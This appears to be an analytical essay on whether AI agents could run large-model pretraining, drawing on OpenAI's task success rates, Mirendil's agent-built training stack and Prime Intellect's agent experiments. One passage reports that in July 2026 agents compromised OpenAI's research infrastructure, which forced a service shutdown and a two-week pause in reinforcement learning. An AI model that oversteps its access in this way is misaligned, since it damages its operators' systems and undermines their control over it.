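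These numbers depend on what counts as a success. For its earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had an AI agent review past sessions and classify the outcome of each task. The report sorted tasks by how long a person would probably have taken and left out those with uncertain outcomes. This method suits a crashed job, because it is clear whether the job runs again. But it probably excludes some of the hardest decisions in pretraining, such as whether to roll back after a loss spike, because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably keep some that they expect an agent to get wrong.

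The training runs in the 79% figure are of unknown size, and most are probably much smaller than a flagship model's. Even so, a failure rate of 21% adds up over a long run. If a run needed one such task a day and the outcomes were independent, the chance of a week without a mistake would be

$$0.79^7 \approx 19\%$$

Most mistakes would do little harm if someone caught them early, and at OpenAI someone usually can. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People also still decided whether to scale up or pause a system, and high-level planning was only a tiny share of the agents' output.

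Less formal evidence from OpenAI bears more directly on tacit knowledge. Several teams there used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts to a main internal channel for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. OpenAI researchers seem to need less of the personal contact that Collins's laser builders depended on, because agents can answer many of their questions.

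But these agents can work with OpenAI's own code and tools, and the people who built those tools are still there to answer questions the agents can't. A newcomer's agents would have neither. OpenAI's experience is good evidence that agents can pass on know-how within an organisation that already has it, but much weaker evidence that they could make up for know-how an organisation lacks.

Agents can also cause interruptions. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, of the latest models it meant to release.

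The price of agents is unlikely to deter people from using them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use by OpenAI's researchers at $23,000 a day. At that rate, agents would cost $1.5 million over the 67 days of the example run on 2,048 H100s. Raising effective training time from 55% to 90% saved $6.2 million in the same example, so agents would roughly pay for themselves if they achieved a quarter of that improvement.

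### One researcher and a large model

Agents can now write the training software as well. *不用人类手写训练框架了！AI自己写代码，训出1B端侧「小钢炮」* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 新浪网, describes a 1-billion-parameter model for local devices that was trained with a framework written by AI. A much larger project followed three months later.

Mirendil, an American start-up, tested whether one researcher could pretrain a large model with agents doing the rest of the work. This produced Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the project took three and a half months and less than $10 million of computing, including the agents, data processing, trial runs and final pretraining. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures. The researcher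 chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust.

The project started with an empty code repository and general libraries such as PyTorch. It used only public data and no existing pretraining framework. On seven code repositories outside its training data, Mirendil-Base predicted the code better on average than every model Mirendil compared it with except Kimi K3. This test measures what the model learned in pretraining, but not whether it can write working software.

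This figure and OpenAI's 25% for inference and serving code measure different things, which may explain the gap. OpenAI counted tasks that agents finished without help, while Mirendil counted lines of code in a project where a person could reject bad work. An agent that fails three times in four can still write almost all of a program if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Training software is also fairly easy to check. Argonne's engineers, for instance, run the same 50 steps after every update and compare the losses.

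凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an article on another Chinese news site, argues that the project has hardly lowered the barrier to training a large model. It mentions that the agents used popular open-source projects as templates. This is a weak objection if the question is whether newcomers can train a model, because they can use the same projects. A stronger objection is that the company already had expertise. Its chief executive worked on AI for mathematics and coding at Google DeepMind, then co-led a team at Anthropic that was trying to build an AI scientist. Others at the company came from Anthropic and xAI.

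Mirendil is therefore best compared with Reka, which also had experts but no inherited tools. Mirendil's agents built a complete set of tools from nothing in a few months. If know-how consists mostly of tools, as the remark about retraining GPT-4 with ten people suggested, this removes a large part of the problem. But the researcher still decided which results to believe, which is what newcomers are worst at. The only demonstration so far comes from a company full of experts, although Mirendil expects that teams in fields such as robotics will be able to train their own models without being experts in pretraining (杨, *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, 2026).

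### Would agents start ahead of a new human team?

Agents have read far more than any engineer could. In August they had no internet access, yet the methods that worked for them all resembled ones in the published literature, so the models had either absorbed those methods in training or worked them out themselves. Prime Intellect was surprised by how few new ideas the agents produced. In the spring, when it required them to propose original ideas, none of their proposals improved on the starting point. This lack of originality matters less for a team that only wants to repeat what others have done, since a newcomer to pretraining mostly needs to apply known remedies at the right time.

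Applying techniques is harder than knowing about them, for agents as well as for people. Marin's engineers knew about QK-norm and decided they didn't need it. In the spring experiment, Claude read about an optimizer called NorMuon, put it on a list of things to try, and tested other ideas first. Both agents also failed to keep checking for new public entries. Claude found Contra-Muon, one of its most useful methods, only because it checked the entries again after a person restarted it. The agents had written instructions from the beginning to keep improving on each new record, but they took the goal to be beating 3,500 steps until somebody explained the instruction explicitly.

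Agents can also monitor training at night. On Lablup's cluster, recovery by hand took up to 53 hours when a failure occurred at night or on a weekend. Claude's long silences were shorter, and they are easy to prevent. In August, a program resent the original instructions whenever an agent got stuck. Constant monitoring is most useful for ordinary failures, where an agent only has to read an error message, choose a remedy and restart the job. For example, an agent might have noticed the expired GPU licences on Lablup's cluster, though someone would still have had to renew them.

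In principle, a lesson that one agent learns can reach every copy at once. Prime Intellect's spring experiment tried something like this with two different models. After separate searches, Claude had reached 3,100 steps and Codex 3,296. Each then wrote down its best directions for the other, and Codex improved to 3,205, still well behind Claude. Later the company gave each agent the full working state of the other's earlier runs, and they finished almost level, at 3,040 for Claude and 3,037 for Codex. They had also searched more by then, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, the difference resembles what Collins found with lasers, where a summary of what worked was much less useful than seeing the whole apparatus.

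Having several copies check each other's work helps less than it might seem. Suppose that three agents each judge a problem correctly 79% of the time and the team follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.79^3 + 3\times 0.79^2\times 0.21 \approx 89\%$$

If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 79%. Copies of one model have the same training and will often share a wrong assumption. Even OpenAI's engineers, with their different backgrounds, mostly voted for the wrong causes when the torch.sum bug disrupted GPT-4.5. Copies can also interfere with each other's work. In one of the August runs, an agent's code changed unexpectedly, and it suspected one of the helper agents it had started in the same folder. It later told its helpers to analyze without editing anything.

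### What would agents lack?

An outside team's agents, like the team itself, have no access to the private records of leading laboratories. Mirendil's agents managed without inherited code, which suggests that private software is not essential. Private records of failures may be harder to do without, because an agent could learn from them what usually happens after a certain kind of spike, or how often an odd reading is harmless. OpenAI's engineers estimated that about half of the worst-looking signs during the GPT-4.5 run meant nothing. An outside agent can learn such proportions only from a few public logs.

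An agent would also have had little practice at large pretraining runs. Developers improve agents by letting them attempt many tasks whose results a program can check. Two agents completed 10,000 runs of a small model in two weeks, but the whole industry has completed far fewer than 10,000 large pretraining runs, each of which takes weeks or months. An agent can practise parts of the job on a small cluster, such as replacing a failed machine, but it can't practise decisions whose results take weeks to appear, such as a change to the learning rate.

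The failures in the spring experiment are more worrying when feedback is slow. When Codex ended a ten-minute run too early, it lost a few minutes and perhaps a good idea. An agent with the same habit in charge of a large run might roll back from a spike that would have recovered, or abandon a healthy run because its loss looked a little high. The opposite habit, trying small variations on one approach for hours, would be damaging in a case like K2-Horizon's, where a program resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times and an engineer had to decide to go further back. The best models in August were much better at rechecking their conclusions, but they too were working on experiments they could rerun within minutes whenever a result was in doubt.

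*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes, though tentatively, that frontier agents still struggle when a research question has no fixed goal or score. The sample was small, and the research team acknowledges being known for a particular view in the debate over self-improving AI. A pretraining run with a published recipe is also much less open-ended than research, because it has a loss to lower, known failures to look for and, increasingly, public curves to compare with. It becomes open-ended when the loss does something the recipe doesn't cover.

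People who rent GPUs remotely don't handle the hardware, so being unable to do physical work puts AI agents at a disadvantage to a human team only when someone has to visit the site. Agents also fall behind when the supplier insists on dealing with a person.

### What has nobody tried?

No public account describes agents keeping a run on thousands of GPUs going through failures without an expert in charge. Mirendil-Base is the nearest case. Neither MoveTheNeedle.news nor 杨 gives the number of chips, how often the run stopped or how often the researcher had to step in, but the $10 million budget puts a rough limit on the size of the run. At $2.95 an hour, it buys about 3.4 million H100 hours, slightly more than the example run of 67 days on 2,048 GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate, that would mean fewer than 70 unplanned stops. The real number was probably lower, because part of the money went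 to agents, data and trials. So the agents may well have handled dozens of hardware failures, but not the hundreds that Meta's software dealt with in 54 days.

Mirendil may soon be able to provide better evidence. In October 2026, it had finished 80% of the training of a second, larger model and 19% of a third, which was larger still, and both were improving about as fast as it had predicted. A full log of those runs, with every stop, diagnosis and human decision, would be the first such record of a run managed mostly by agents. Readers could use it to check how often the researcher overruled the agents and whether the agents had usually been right.

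Even a complete log wouldn't show how the agents would do without an expert. Testing that would require running the same agents on the same machines with someone who had never trained a large model, or with no human involved. Each attempt would cost around $10 million, so few organisations would pay for several just to compare them.

Cheaper tests could measure each skill separately. Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test its fault-finding tool, and researchers could test an agent the same way, by causing a failure and asking it to find the faulty machine. They could also hide a bug in a small training program and see whether an agent notices that the model is learning less than it should. The bug would have to be new, because agents may already have read about SmolLM3's duplicated slices and Argonne's frozen scale factors and could identify those from memory.
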